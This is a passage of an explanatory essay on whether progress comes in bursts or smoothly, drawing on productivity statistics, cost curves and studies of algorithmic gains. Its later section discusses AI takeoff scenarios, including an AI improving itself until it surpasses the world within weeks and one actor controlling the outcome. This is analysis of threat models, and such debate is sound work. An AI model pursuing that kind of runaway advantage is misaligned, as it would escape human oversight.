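How smooth progress looks then depends on how long one watches. Phthalic anhydride, an industrial chemical used in plastics, fell in cost by an average of 0.076 a year on the logarithmic scale, about 7%, over an 18-year record. The typical random shock was twice as large, at 0.152. Shocks partly cancel, so they grow with the square root of the time while the trend grows with the time itself:

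| Period | Trend | Typical random shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 4 years | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 16 years | 1.22 | 0.61 |

Someone watching this industry for one year would see jumps in both directions and might miss the trend, but over 16 years the trend is twice as large as the noise. Milk varied much less, with a trend of 0.020 and typical shocks of 0.023, so its trend exceeded the noise within two years.

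*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that the Ford Model T followed Wright's law quite well, but that any formula is likely to fail when the technology itself changes substantially, which is when a general discovery would have its effect. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), on machines that split water to make hydrogen, notes that the evidence for experience curves is strong for solar panels but that not every technology follows one. Different parts of the same machine may also become cheaper for different reasons. Studies of cost curves probably have a selection problem that mirrors AI Impacts', since the technologies with long cost records are mostly ones that kept improving and stayed on the market.

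*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) brings together a decade of this research at Oxford. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, extended it from the cost of technologies to their use. They assembled data on 120 mature technologies and developed a method for forecasting any technology that spreads along an S-curve. Their median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 85,000 terawatt-hours a year, roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today, with a 90% range of 18,000 to 290,000. Technological change can be predictable, in the sense that forecasters know how wrong they are likely to be, even when the top of their range is 16 times the bottom.

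### From steps to trends

The steps in the component catalogues and the smooth cost curves can describe the same progress, because most products depend on many parts and processes, which rarely all improve in the same year. Suppose a machine's performance is the average of the performance of its 100 parts, and each part has a one-in-ten chance each year of improving by half its original value. Each part goes an average of about ten years between improvements. But in about three years out of four, between 7 and 13 parts improve, so the machine gains between 3.5% and 6.5% of its original performance.

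Competition between technologies has a similar effect. Gas-discharge lamps did not improve for almost twenty years, but lighting as a whole did, because arc-discharge lamps were getting better.

Combining many technologies in one record, or many parts in one machine, does not guarantee smooth progress. Grace expected narrow records, such as the top speed of one make of car, to jump more than broad ones, but then noticed a reason why the opposite may happen. A narrow record can rise smoothly for years below a broad one, then abruptly change the broad record's slope when it overtakes it, as aeroplanes did to the record for crossing the Atlantic. A machine's performance can also jump if a few parts matter far more than the rest. If one of 100 parts accounted for 80% of the machine's performance, that performance would jump whenever the part did, however steadily the other 99 improved.

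## Productivity growth in whole economies

A national economy combines far more technologies than any machine does, so its productivity figures show how much of a burst is still visible in the total. Some economists see one or two great waves since the late 19th century, while others see growth so regular that a straight line fits it.

### One big wave

The best-known case that productivity growth comes in waves is economist Robert Gordon's *U.S. Economic Growth since 1870* (1999). Gordon measured the growth of American total factor productivity between ordinary years so that the Great Depression and the world wars would not distort the figures.

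| Period | Yearly growth, simple measure | Yearly growth, adjusted measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1871–91 | 0.56% | 0.21% |
| 1891–1913 | 1.20% | 0.86% |
| 1913–28 | 1.43% | 1.01% |
| 1928–50 | 1.90% | 1.01% |
| 1950–64 | 2.35% | 1.86% |
| 1964–72 | 2.07% | 1.69% |
| 1972–79 | 1.12% | 1.04% |
| 1979–88 | 0.90% | 0.34% |
| 1988–96 | 0.67% | 0.26% |

Growth on the simple measure sped up for about eighty years, then slowed to roughly its original rate. Gordon called this "one big wave". He suggested that slow growth might be normal, and that economists should explain the fast growth between the First World War and the early 1970s.

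Robert Gordon's explanation for the wave in American productivity growth was that the inventions of the late 19th and early 20th centuries were more fundamental than later ones. He put them in four groups: electricity; the internal combustion engine; chemicals, plastics and drugs; and the telephone, radio, films and television. He considered much of what followed secondary. The video recorder, for example, combined television and films but mattered far less than either. In *Interpreting the "One Big Wave" in U.S. Long-Term Productivity Growth* (2000), he added that limits on immigration and imports had pushed up American wages for a time, which encouraged firms to become more productive. David and Wright gave a similar reason for the surge in factory productivity in the 1920s.

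Gordon's wave is evidence that growth is uneven, but it peaked decades after the inventions, so it does not support the idea of a quick burst of applications. In *Productivity and Growth over the Years at BPEA* (2021), Gordon attributes part of the delay to the Depression and the war, which kept firms from using many inventions until after 1945. Productivity growth slowed once firms had put these delayed inventions to use.

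The adjusted measure counts workers' schooling as part of labour input. It also counts the lorries, tractors and buildings that firms kept using in the Depression and the war, when they were hardly investing, but that official statistics assumed they had scrapped. Counting more labour and capital leaves less growth to attribute to productivity. The wave still appears, but productivity growth is flat at around 1% a year from 1891 to 1950 and peaks after that.

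Economists still disagree about when productivity growth peaked. Gordon's *Revisiting U.S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century* makes further corrections and puts the fastest growth in 1928–50. Alexander Field, the critic of general-purpose technologies, called 1929–41 the most technologically progressive years of the century. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, reply that Field used old figures that made too little allowance for education. The share of American teenagers in high school rose from 11% in 1900 to 68% in 1938. Allowing for this rise, they estimate productivity growth at 1.86% a year in 1929–41, 1.98% in 1948–60 and 2.21% in 1960–73. The estimated peak can therefore move by thirty years depending on how economists measure schooling and machinery, which makes it hard to link the peak to any one discovery.

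Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2014), in *Productivity trends from 1890 to 2012 in advanced countries*, found two waves of productivity growth in 13 countries, a big one that followed the inventions on Gordon's list and a small one that followed computers. The big wave reached the United States between the wars and the other countries after 1945, and Bergeaud and colleagues note that it came long after firms could have put the inventions to use. European engineers knew about electric motors as early as American engineers did, so the date of the discovery can't explain the difference in timing. Wars explain some of it. Bergeaud and colleagues found that wars sharply lowered productivity in countries where the fighting took place, so part of Europe's rapid growth after 1945 was probably recovery.

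### Steady percentages and steady amounts

Growth in income per person looks much smoother. The economist Charles Jones has often pointed out that American income per person has grown at close to 2% a year, and he finds it puzzling that this growth has not sped up even though the number of researchers has risen enormously.

Income per person can grow steadily while productivity growth changes, because income also depends on how much people work. American output per hour grew by 2.85% a year from 1948 to 1965 but only about 1.5% a year from 1970 to 1995, according to Gordon. But income per person kept growing at about 2% a year in the later period, partly because more women took paid jobs. Steady income growth is therefore weak evidence that technology advanced steadily.

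Income that seems to have grown by a steady percentage over a long period may not have done so. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) fitted a constant-percentage growth curve and a simple quadratic curve to American income per person since 1890. The quadratic fitted slightly better, while the constant-percentage curve missed the latest figure of around $60,000 by about $8,000. Philippon concluded that the fair test of a growth model is whether it can forecast years outside the data used to fit it.

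Philippon proposes that total factor productivity grows by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. If American productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 a year since. Using only data from 1947 to 1983, the constant-percentage model predicts far too much growth by 2019, while the constant-amount model comes close. In each of 23 countries between 1890 and 2019, the percentage model's ten-year forecasts had larger errors, typically by 30% to 60%.

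Income per person still rises by growing amounts in this model, because firms add capital as productivity rises. But productivity's percentage growth falls, because the same amount is added each year to a higher level. If productivity is set at 1 in 1947 and rises by 0.0245 a year, its growth rate is 2.45% in 1947, 1.6% in 1970, 1.1% in 1995 and 0.9% in 2019. Philippon therefore interprets much of the slowdown that Gordon sees after 1970 as steady progress.

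The years before 1930 don't fit the same line, so Philippon's history is a series of straight lines with breaks between them. With productivity in 1890 set at 1, the yearly gain more than tripled in about 1933, from 0.017 to 0.057. For earlier centuries he used British income per person as a stand-in for productivity, and found breaks between 1650 and 1700 and around 1830. He links the breaks to general-purpose technologies, and the American one to electricity. On this account, a general discovery moves the economy to a larger yearly gain, perhaps for a century, rather than setting off a short burst. Philippon leaves open whether the effect eventually wears off.

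The two models give very different estimates of how much an earlier discovery would have raised productivity. If productivity grows by percentages, having the American productivity boom of the 1930s in the 1910s instead would have made productivity today 58% higher, because every later gain would have built on a higher level. If productivity grows by amounts, it would be about 10% higher. Philippon finds the larger figure implausible. The comparison is not independent evidence for his model, but it shows how much the estimated benefit of an early breakthrough depends on the assumption that discoveries multiply one another.

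Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, ran a more formal test of whether productivity grows by constant percentages or constant amounts, using American data up to 2022. They started with odds that strongly favoured constant percentages and revised them as each forecast succeeded or failed. The evidence was inconclusive until about 1960, after which the odds moved almost entirely to constant amounts. Professional forecasters' predictions also fitted constant amounts better. The three economists concede that they could not have ruled out a model in which productivity curves upwards more gently than it does under constant percentages.

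This is good evidence against constant percentage growth in productivity since the Second World War. It is much weaker evidence about general discoveries, because the link to electricity depends on a single American break that could have happened any time between the late 1920s and the war. Factory redesign, the Depression and a change in wages all fall in or near that period. There are also too few breaks to test whether general discoveries cause them.

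### Why bursts can vanish in the total

A technology's yearly effect on national productivity is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by its own yearly gain. An industry that makes up 1% of the economy and doubles its efficiency in 20 years gains about 3.5% a year, which adds 0.035% a year to national productivity. If national productivity is growing by 1% a year, this industry supplies about a thirtieth of the growth. Even if the doubling came in a single year, it would add only 0.7%, about the size of an ordinary yearly fluctuation.

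An industry's share may also shrink because its technology is improving. If the cost of light halves and people buy the same amount of it, spending on light halves too. Later improvements of the same size then count for half as much in total productivity growth. A rapidly improving technology keeps or increases its weight only if people buy much more of it as the price falls, as they did with computing.

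Adding up the contributions of many technologies also smooths out their bursts. Suppose each technology contributes nothing in nine years out of ten and 10 units in the other, for an average of 1 unit a year. The standard deviation of its yearly contribution is 3 units, or 300% of the average. If the bursts are independent, they partly cancel, as yearly shocks to costs do over time, and the standard deviation of the total as a share of its average shrinks as 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of technologies.

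This no longer holds if something makes the bursts coincide. The right-hand column below is based on an assumed correlation of 0.01 between the contributions of any two technologies, which is too weak for anyone studying two industries to notice.

| Number of technologies | Swings relative to the average, independent bursts | Swings relative to the average, slightly correlated bursts |
|---|---|---|
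| 1 | 300% | 300% |
| 100 | 30% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 30% |

With 10,000 technologies, a tiny correlation between them makes swings in overall growth ten times as large as they would be if the technologies were independent, and adding more technologies hardly reduces the swings further. A general discovery could create such a correlation by enabling improvements in many industries at once, but so could a war, an investment boom or a rise in wages. National growth should therefore be smooth even if every industry advances in bursts, as long as the bursts are unrelated. A national wave suggests a common cause but does not show which one. Swings can also occur when a few technologies contribute far more than the rest, as the power laws for the value of inventions showed.

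### Mushrooms and yeast

Arnold Harberger's distinction between yeast and mushrooms, which David and Wright applied to factories, is a way of looking for such a common cause. Harberger ranked industries by productivity growth, fastest first, and plotted their cumulative contribution to the national gain against their cumulative share of the economy. If every industry improves at a similar rate, the line is nearly straight, which is the yeast pattern. If a few industries make all the gains while others become less productive, the line rises steeply and then falls, which is the mushroom pattern.

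Harberger found that productivity growth in the United States between 1948 and 1985 was concentrated in a few industries, and that different industries led in different periods. For earlier decades he had only an impression that cars and tyres led in the 1920s, refrigerators in the 1930s and drugs in the 1940s. He thought that growth had "1001 different causes".

Bakker and colleagues estimated productivity growth in 38 industries from 1899 to 1941. The fastest improvers were entertainment, electric utilities and transport equipment, all of which Gordon would count among the great inventions. But the three industries that added most to national productivity were wholesale and retail trade, railways and farming. Trade ranked only 24th in productivity growth, but it made up 14% of the economy. The fastest-improving industry did not contribute the most in any period.

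Bakker and colleagues also found that an industry's record in one period was a poor guide to the next. The rank correlations between successive periods were 0.4, 0.0 and 0.2, where 1 means the industries kept exactly the same order. In an earlier version of the study, *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (2015), they concluded that American growth looked like yeast because gains were widespread, but was really mushrooms because the gains came from many unrelated improvements rather than one source.

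Their estimates of what the great inventions contributed depend heavily on what counts as an effect of them:

| What counts | Share of productivity growth |
|---|---|
| Great-invention industries, without shops, 1899–1941 | 21% |
| The same, with wholesale and retail trade | 38% |
| With trade and estimated spillovers within manufacturing, 1920s | 50% |
| With trade and estimated spillovers within manufacturing, 1929–41 | 56% |

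Lorries and telephones helped shops, but shops also grew larger and changed how they worked, so crediting the great inventions with the whole gain overstates their effect. Bakker and colleagues conclude that these inventions did not dominate. This fits their lower estimates, but in the higher ones four groups of inventions supply half of all productivity growth, which is a large share. The study is stronger evidence against the idea that a single discovery drove the economy. Even with spillovers included, electricity supplied about 0.23 percentage points of the 1.63% yearly productivity growth in the 1920s, or 14%, when its effect was supposedly at its height.

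The pattern of productivity growth across industries doesn't by itself identify the cause. Napoletano, Roventini and Sapio (2004), in *Yeast vs. Mushrooms*, show that a single source can produce "mushroom" growth, concentrated in a few industries, if some industries are much better than others at absorbing new knowledge. For example, if one discovery could help every industry but only a tenth of them have the skills to use it, the gains will be concentrated even though they have a common cause. Prado (2013), in *Yeast or mushrooms?*, found that growth in Swedish manufacturing between 1869 and 1912 looked more like mushrooms, but for the same reason this doesn't rule out a general discovery.

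Studies of individual businesses give another reason to expect productivity to grow smoothly across the whole economy. *How Destructive Is Innovation?* (Daniel Garcia-Macia, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow, 2019) uses employment records from American businesses between 1983 and 2013 to estimate where productivity growth came from. It concludes that most came from existing firms, and that firms improving their own products mattered more than firms taking over competitors' markets. The evidence is indirect, because it relies on changes in firms' employment. If new products were constantly wiping out old ones, many firms would grow or shrink drastically, and fewer did than such a model predicts.

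This supports the view that progress comes mostly from accumulated improvements, but an improvement can still apply a general discovery. A supermarket that installs barcode scanners is an existing firm improving its own service, although the scanners depend on the laser and the computer.

### The computer surge

Gordon wrote in 1999 that he did not expect the big wave to be repeated in his readers' lifetimes. American productivity growth was already speeding up. The figures in Gordon's 2021 article cover the whole economy, including government and farming:

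| Period | Yearly growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1948–65 | 2.85% |
| 1965–70 | 2.11% |
| 1970–80 | 1.43% |
| 1980–95 | 1.50% |
| 1995–2004 | 2.58% |
| 2004–10 | 1.68% |
| 2010–19 | 0.82% |

Bakker and colleagues cite estimates by David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of how much computers contributed to growth in output per hour in American business outside farming in 1995–2004. Productivity gains in making information and communications technology added 0.72 percentage points a year, and the growing stock of such equipment in use added 0.78. The total of 1.5 points is more than twice the 0.69 that Crafts estimated for 1974–90. Other kinds of capital added 0.44 points, and productivity gains in the rest of the economy added 0.90.

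The industry that made the equipment was small, so its own productivity must have grown very fast. An industry that makes up 5% of the economy would have to become about 14% more productive every year to add 0.72 percentage points to national productivity growth. This is close to the popular idea of a burst, in which one field progresses fast enough to show up in national statistics.

William Nordhaus, another economist, credited computers with much less of the acceleration after 1995. His 2002 estimates, which Gordon reviews, attributed between 17% and 38% of it to the makers of computers, software and communications equipment, depending on the measure. Most of the disagreement arose because Nordhaus did not count the gains to firms that used the equipment. The wider estimate, which includes those gains, is more useful for judging a general discovery, since such a discovery is supposed to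 matter through its uses. But some of the money spent on computers would have earned a return elsewhere, as Fogel argued about railways.

The surge in productivity growth that came with computers was limited to some economies. Bergeaud and colleagues found that American productivity growth turned upwards in the mid-1990s while growth in the euro area turned downwards, although companies in both places could buy the same machines. Erik Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang found a likely reason in data on hundreds of American firms, which gained from computers when they also changed their organisation and business practices. Philippon's figures show a similar divide within Europe. The yearly gain in productivity, measured in units of American productivity in 1947, fell from 0.037 before 1990 to 0.016 afterwards in the euro area, while in Sweden it rose from 0.022 to 0.028.

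The American surge had ended by the mid-2000s. In *Comments on Daniel Sichel's Review Article* (2016), Gordon took this as a sign that the main effects of the digital revolution were largely over and that future change would be gradual. The nine-year surge was short compared with the waves from steam and electricity, but it began about half a century after the first electronic computers.

### AI in the productivity figures

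American productivity has grown faster again in the 2020s, and economists disagree about whether AI is responsible. On 5 November 2026 the government first estimated that output per hour had grown at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*). In December the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised the rate to 4.9%, the highest since the third quarter of 2020. Output also grew at 4.9%, while hours of work did not change.

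An annualized quarterly rate of 4.9% means that productivity rose by about 1.2% in three months, so small errors in measuring output or hours have a large effect on it. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity rose by 2.4%. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, which is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, but close to the average of 2.2% since 1947.

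The timing also fits poorly with an explanation based on AI. The period since 2019 begins three years before ChatGPT appeared and includes the pandemic, which changed both the kinds of work people did and how they did it. Manufacturing has had no surge, as its productivity has grown by only 0.3% a year since 2019 and fell in the latest quarter. This rules out growth spread evenly across the whole economy, but it is not strong evidence against AI, which so far has been more useful in offices than in factories.

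Economists who try to predict AI's effect also multiply the share of the economy affected by the gain in that share. Daron Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimated that over ten years AI would affect tasks worth about 4.6% of the economy and cut their costs by about 14%. Total factor productivity would then rise by about 0.66% over the decade, too little to see in national statistics. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, applied the same framework but read the evidence differently, mostly on how many tasks AI will take over and how much it will save on each. Their median estimate was 0.68 points every year, about ten times as much. Both estimates relied on early experiments with AI, so they are a poor guide to what newer systems can do.

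By the same multiplication, AI would have to keep cutting costs by 8% a year in tasks that make up a tenth of the economy to add the 0.8 points a year needed to explain the recent figures. Capital deepening, as firms buy more computing equipment, could also account for part of the rise in output per hour. The figures may instead understate AI's effect if statisticians are missing the intangible investments that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described.

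Even a lasting change in productivity growth takes many years to detect. Suppose that growth normally varies from year to year by about 1.5 percentage points either side of its average. A lasting rise of 1 point would then take about nine years to stand out clearly from chance, and a rise of half a point would take 36 years. According to Philippon's study, British growth changed pace in about 1830, but nobody could have recognised the change from the figures available until about 1850.

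Even experts can miss a large change in productivity growth while it is happening. In 1971 the economist George Perry examined the slowdown in American productivity growth since 1965 and attributed it to temporary causes and to the growing number of women and teenagers at work. He forecast growth of 2.9% a year for the 1970s, but the actual rate was 1.43%. Estimates of past growth also change. Growth in 1965–70 was 1.6% a year in Perry's data, but is 2.1% in today's estimate. That difference of 0.5 percentage points is more than half of the gap between American productivity growth since 2019 and growth in the previous cycle.

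## The dispute over whether AI advances by large or small discoveries

Since 2008, people who worry about AI's dangers have argued about whether AI improves through a few large discoveries or many small ones. If one team finds a general method far better than anyone else's, it may pull so far ahead that nobody can catch up. If the gains are many and small, the leading team's rivals will probably stay a few months behind.

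Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, explains why the dispute affects what people should do now. After a sudden leap, one company or government would control the outcome, and it would need safety methods that worked the first time. Gradual progress would give people time to test weaker systems, but the result would depend on competition among many companies and countries, so laws would matter more. Hanson adds that designing one AI whose values don't drift is enough only if a single AI leads. If many AIs are at similar levels, preventing drift would take strong global governance.

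### Hanson, Yudkowsky and AlphaGo Zero

Hanson expects rapid change once AI can replace most workers, but expects it to be spread across the world. He argues that research on innovation shows that most of the value usually comes from many small innovations, and that computer science has followed the same pattern. He accepts some exceptions, such as nuclear weapons. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he explained the pattern by saying that a big idea usually needs many small ones to make it work, which smooths out its effect.

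The view that AI advances by many small discoveries can be consistent with evidence that the top tenth of innovations earn between 48% and 93% of the returns, because that tenth may include many innovations. If a field makes 1,000 advances and the best 100 hold 80% of the value, each of those 100 is worth 0.8% of the total on average. For one team to pull far ahead, a single advance has to be worth much more than that.

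Hanson's opponent in the 2008 debate was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thought that an AI able to improve itself could surpass the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. They nicknamed this "foom". In 2017 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero gave Yudkowsky a new argument. Earlier versions had trained on games between human experts, but AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go, and after three days of playing against itself it was better than any human.

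Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, pointed out that DeepMind had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and got a stronger player. As he understood Hanson's view, the need for such knowledge was supposed to prevent rapid gains. The design was also simpler, with one neural network replacing two, and a single laboratory had built it without components from a wider market. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to far surpassing every professional, without any AI improving itself.

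Hanson replied that one large advance should hardly change anyone's estimate of how common large advances are, just as one big earthquake shouldn't change estimates of how common big earthquakes are. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. The arithmetic supports him. If one notable advance in a hundred is exceptional, the next hundred have a 63% chance of including at least one exceptional advance, but only about a 1% chance of including two in a row.

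The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later commented that much of Yudkowsky's essay also applied to the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which beat more specialised programs with a simple design and a great deal of computing power. The two models might be Hanson's two lumps in a row. But GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as GPT-2, so much of its advantage came from spending, which a rich rival could match.

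Language models also weaken the case that AI can do without human knowledge, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. AlphaGo Zero did not need human games because the rules of Go determine who has won, so a program can generate its own practice. Few jobs allow this. The evidence since 2017 supports both Yudkowsky's view that one simple design can work for many tasks and Hanson's view that accumulated knowledge matters.

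In an interview with AI Impacts, Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, partly because experienced researchers thought many problems remained. Progress since then has been far faster than he expected. But his mistake was about speed, and a field can advance quickly in small steps.

### The citation test

Hanson proposed using citations to check whether AI research is unusually lumpy, with a few discoveries mattering far more than they do in other fields. When researchers divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the distribution is almost the same in most fields. If AI were lumpier, he reasoned, its citations should be more unequal than those of other fields, but he expected that they would not be. In the 2019 interview he added that the most cited papers account for a relatively small share of all citations.

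He also noticed the main weakness of the test, which is that researchers may cite a paper according to its rank within its field, regardless of how large the advance was. Suppose the best advance in one field is worth twice as much as the second best, while in another it is worth a hundred times as much. If everyone cites the best paper available, the top papers in both fields may collect the same number of citations, and the two curves will look identical.

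Hanson thought this unlikely and wanted clear evidence that lumpiness differs between fields. The top tenth's share of returns ranges from 48% to 93% across data sets, which hints that it does, although the data sets also cover different kinds of innovation. Patent citations are limited evidence too, because they are a poor measure of a patent's value to its owner. Companies also keep some of their best methods secret, so there are no papers on those methods to cite. A finding that AI's citations look normal would therefore be weak evidence that its progress is normal.

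### Crowded fields and neglected corners

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has since become the main defender of gradual progress. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that somebody will build a slightly worse version of something before the thing itself, because the worse version is easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would already transform the world. As a test of his view, he predicted that world output, which now takes about 25 years to double, will double within four years (growth of about 19% a year) before it ever doubles within one. Astral Codex Ten reports that he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

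Christiano's argument depends partly on how many people are working on a problem. If a goal is obviously valuable, many teams pursue it and somebody finds each improvement soon after it becomes possible, so large undiscovered gains have little time to build up. A small field can miss such gains for years. On this view a jump in Go is unsurprising, because little money depended on playing it well. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky disagreed in a 2021 discussion about how big that jump was, and Christiano thought Yudkowsky overestimated it.

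Critics reply that the successful technique may come from a neglected part of a crowded field. When the Wright brothers began, many people were working on flight, including balloons and airships, but few on heavier-than-air machines. If a theory can explain any jump afterwards by saying that its part of the field was neglected, the theory makes no predictions.

Christiano answers that a new technique usually starts out worse than the old one and improves faster. In an important field, investors notice and put in money well before the new technique overtakes the old one, so it is no longer neglected by the time it matters. He accepted that a big commercial use of AI that came from a clever insight in a field with few researchers would count seriously against his view. In 2021 he considered even language models a small field, at least a thousand times smaller than semiconductors, and expected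 work on anything close to transformative AI to be much more crowded.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether a slightly worse version of a technology has only slightly smaller effects. Yudkowsky argued that a forerunner with 95% of the technology need not have 10% of the impact. He noted that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not just slower aeroplanes, and that chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also thought AlphaGo contained very little new technique, yet it broke the trend in computer Go. Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution was not selecting for science or technology, whereas companies will be trying to make AI useful at every stage.

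Christiano's reply weakens the analogy with evolution, but AI could still jump when it crosses a threshold. Such a threshold made the first non-stop Atlantic flight a jump, even though aeroplanes had been improving gradually and people had been trying to make them useful too.

### One large change or many small ones?

Language models provide a more direct test, because researchers can rebuild old designs and measure how much each change helped. They usually measure efficiency, meaning how much less computation a new method needs to reach the same quality. By one estimate, better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this gain came from.

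They compared two kinds of neural network. An LSTM, the standard design before 2017, processes text in order and carries forward a compressed summary of the earlier text. A transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can draw directly on every earlier word in its window and give more weight to the relevant ones. They also estimated the gain from a change in how developers divide computing power between a larger model and more training text. Finally, they removed smaller improvements from a modern transformer to see how much each contributed.

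| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency at 2023 computing budgets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The gains multiply, so the shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale. Most of the smaller changes each improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. At small scale, multiplying the separate gains from all the changes, including the transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold.

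Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress is more "punctuated" than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of design. This is the best quantitative support for Yudkowsky's view that a few insights matter most. But the benefit of the transformer arrived gradually, because its advantage over the LSTM grows with the amount of computation. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy quality target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At 2017 computing budgets, the estimated gap was 77 times.

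Computing budgets have grown about fourfold a year, so the transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM has grown by about 63% a year without any further discovery. At that rate, the advantage becomes about 19 times as large in six years. One discovery can therefore produce a smooth exponential curve. This could explain how a very important invention like the transformer can be hardly visible on a graph of translation quality over time, as Christiano had remarked.

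The apparent rate of progress also depends on the comparison. If researchers compare the same series of models, which use a further refinement called mixture of experts, with ordinary transformers instead of LSTMs, the gain is a constant factor of two, and progress appears to have stopped.

The estimates for 2023 are extrapolated from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models had that year. The two big changes still account for most of the gain if the estimated difference in how LSTMs and transformers scale is 25% higher or lower, but nobody has trained an LSTM at the scale of a leading model to check. The total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5. Better data or small improvements that the team did not test may explain the gap. If small improvements explained all of it, the transformer's share would fall from 72% to about 59%.

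The study stops at 2023 and covers only the efficiency of training, so it leaves out the later shift to models that work through a problem in many steps before answering. By another estimate, that shift was equivalent to using ten times as much training computation. The transformer also need not be counted as one discovery. Researchers had used its central idea, attention, for machine translation about three years before the 2017 design, which combined it with several other ideas.

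Even if the transformer was a single large discovery, it did not give Google a lasting lead, because Google published the design and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. A large discovery gives a company a lasting lead only if rivals cannot copy it, so the size of discoveries does not by itself determine which company leads.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives a finer record of small improvements. Competitors try to train a small language model to a fixed quality on eight powerful chips in the shortest time. The contest started from a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that took 45 minutes.

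| Date | Record time | Speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes | 15 times |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19 times |
| February 2026 | 95.2 seconds | 28 times |
| June 2026 | 77.3 seconds | 35 times |

The first fifteenfold gain came from 21 changes, averaging about 14% each. Among the early records listed in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), the largest single step after Karpathy's version cut the time from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes and combined several changes to the model's design. That step accounted for 22% of the gain over the first ten entries, measured the same way as the transformer's 72%.

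Progress was still uneven over time. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near 3 minutes from January until July 2025 and then began falling again. It took about 17 months for the record run to become 2.3 times as fast as in January 2025, a much slower pace than that of the first fifteenfold gain.

The speedrun's design rules out the kind of discovery that Yudkowsky has in mind, which makes it weaker evidence for Hanson than it looks. Every entrant starts from a transformer, so the largest change in the field's recent history is already in the baseline. The models are also small, and a method that helps only at large scale would never set a record. The speedrun shows how people improve a design after the big discovery, a stage at which Gundlach and colleagues would also expect many modest gains.

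Many of the ideas also came from earlier work. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, broke down a 31-fold gain in training speed by the source of the ideas. Ideas imported from elsewhere made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3 times as fast, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the gain therefore came from the spread of existing knowledge. *Aster* (2026), a paper on an AI system for research, also credits the contest with the Muon optimizer, a method for adjusting a model's parameters. The developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 later used Muon to train it.

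AI systems have recently begun to set records, but their improvements have so far been small. In the main contest, Aster reduced the record time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in February 2026, mostly by using the chips more efficiently. Two earlier AI systems had contributed gains of 0.9% and 1.3%. Wang (2026) reported a further AI record in June that cut the time by 3%. In a related contest that counts training steps, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes AI agents that ran about 10,000 experiments and lowered the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. All these systems worked on a design that people had already refined heavily, so the results are weak evidence about whether AI could make an advance as large as the transformer.

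### Steady progress and sudden effects

Even if AI improves in many small steps, its effects may arrive suddenly. Yudkowsky argued that one can always find a continuous step in the process, but the result can still be discontinuous for the people it affects. The first nuclear reactor, for example, could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it actually could. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI whose ability, on a scale like IQ, triples every year. Researchers may notice only a better score on some test in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but it transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200, even though the rate of improvement is the same.

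Outside obstacles can also hide gradual progress. Yudkowsky doubted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled over a one-year period, partly because regulation can keep a useful technology out of the economy. He noted that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when design is no longer the main delay. If regulation delays AI's early benefits, world output may change little until a much more powerful system arrives, even if AI has improved steadily.

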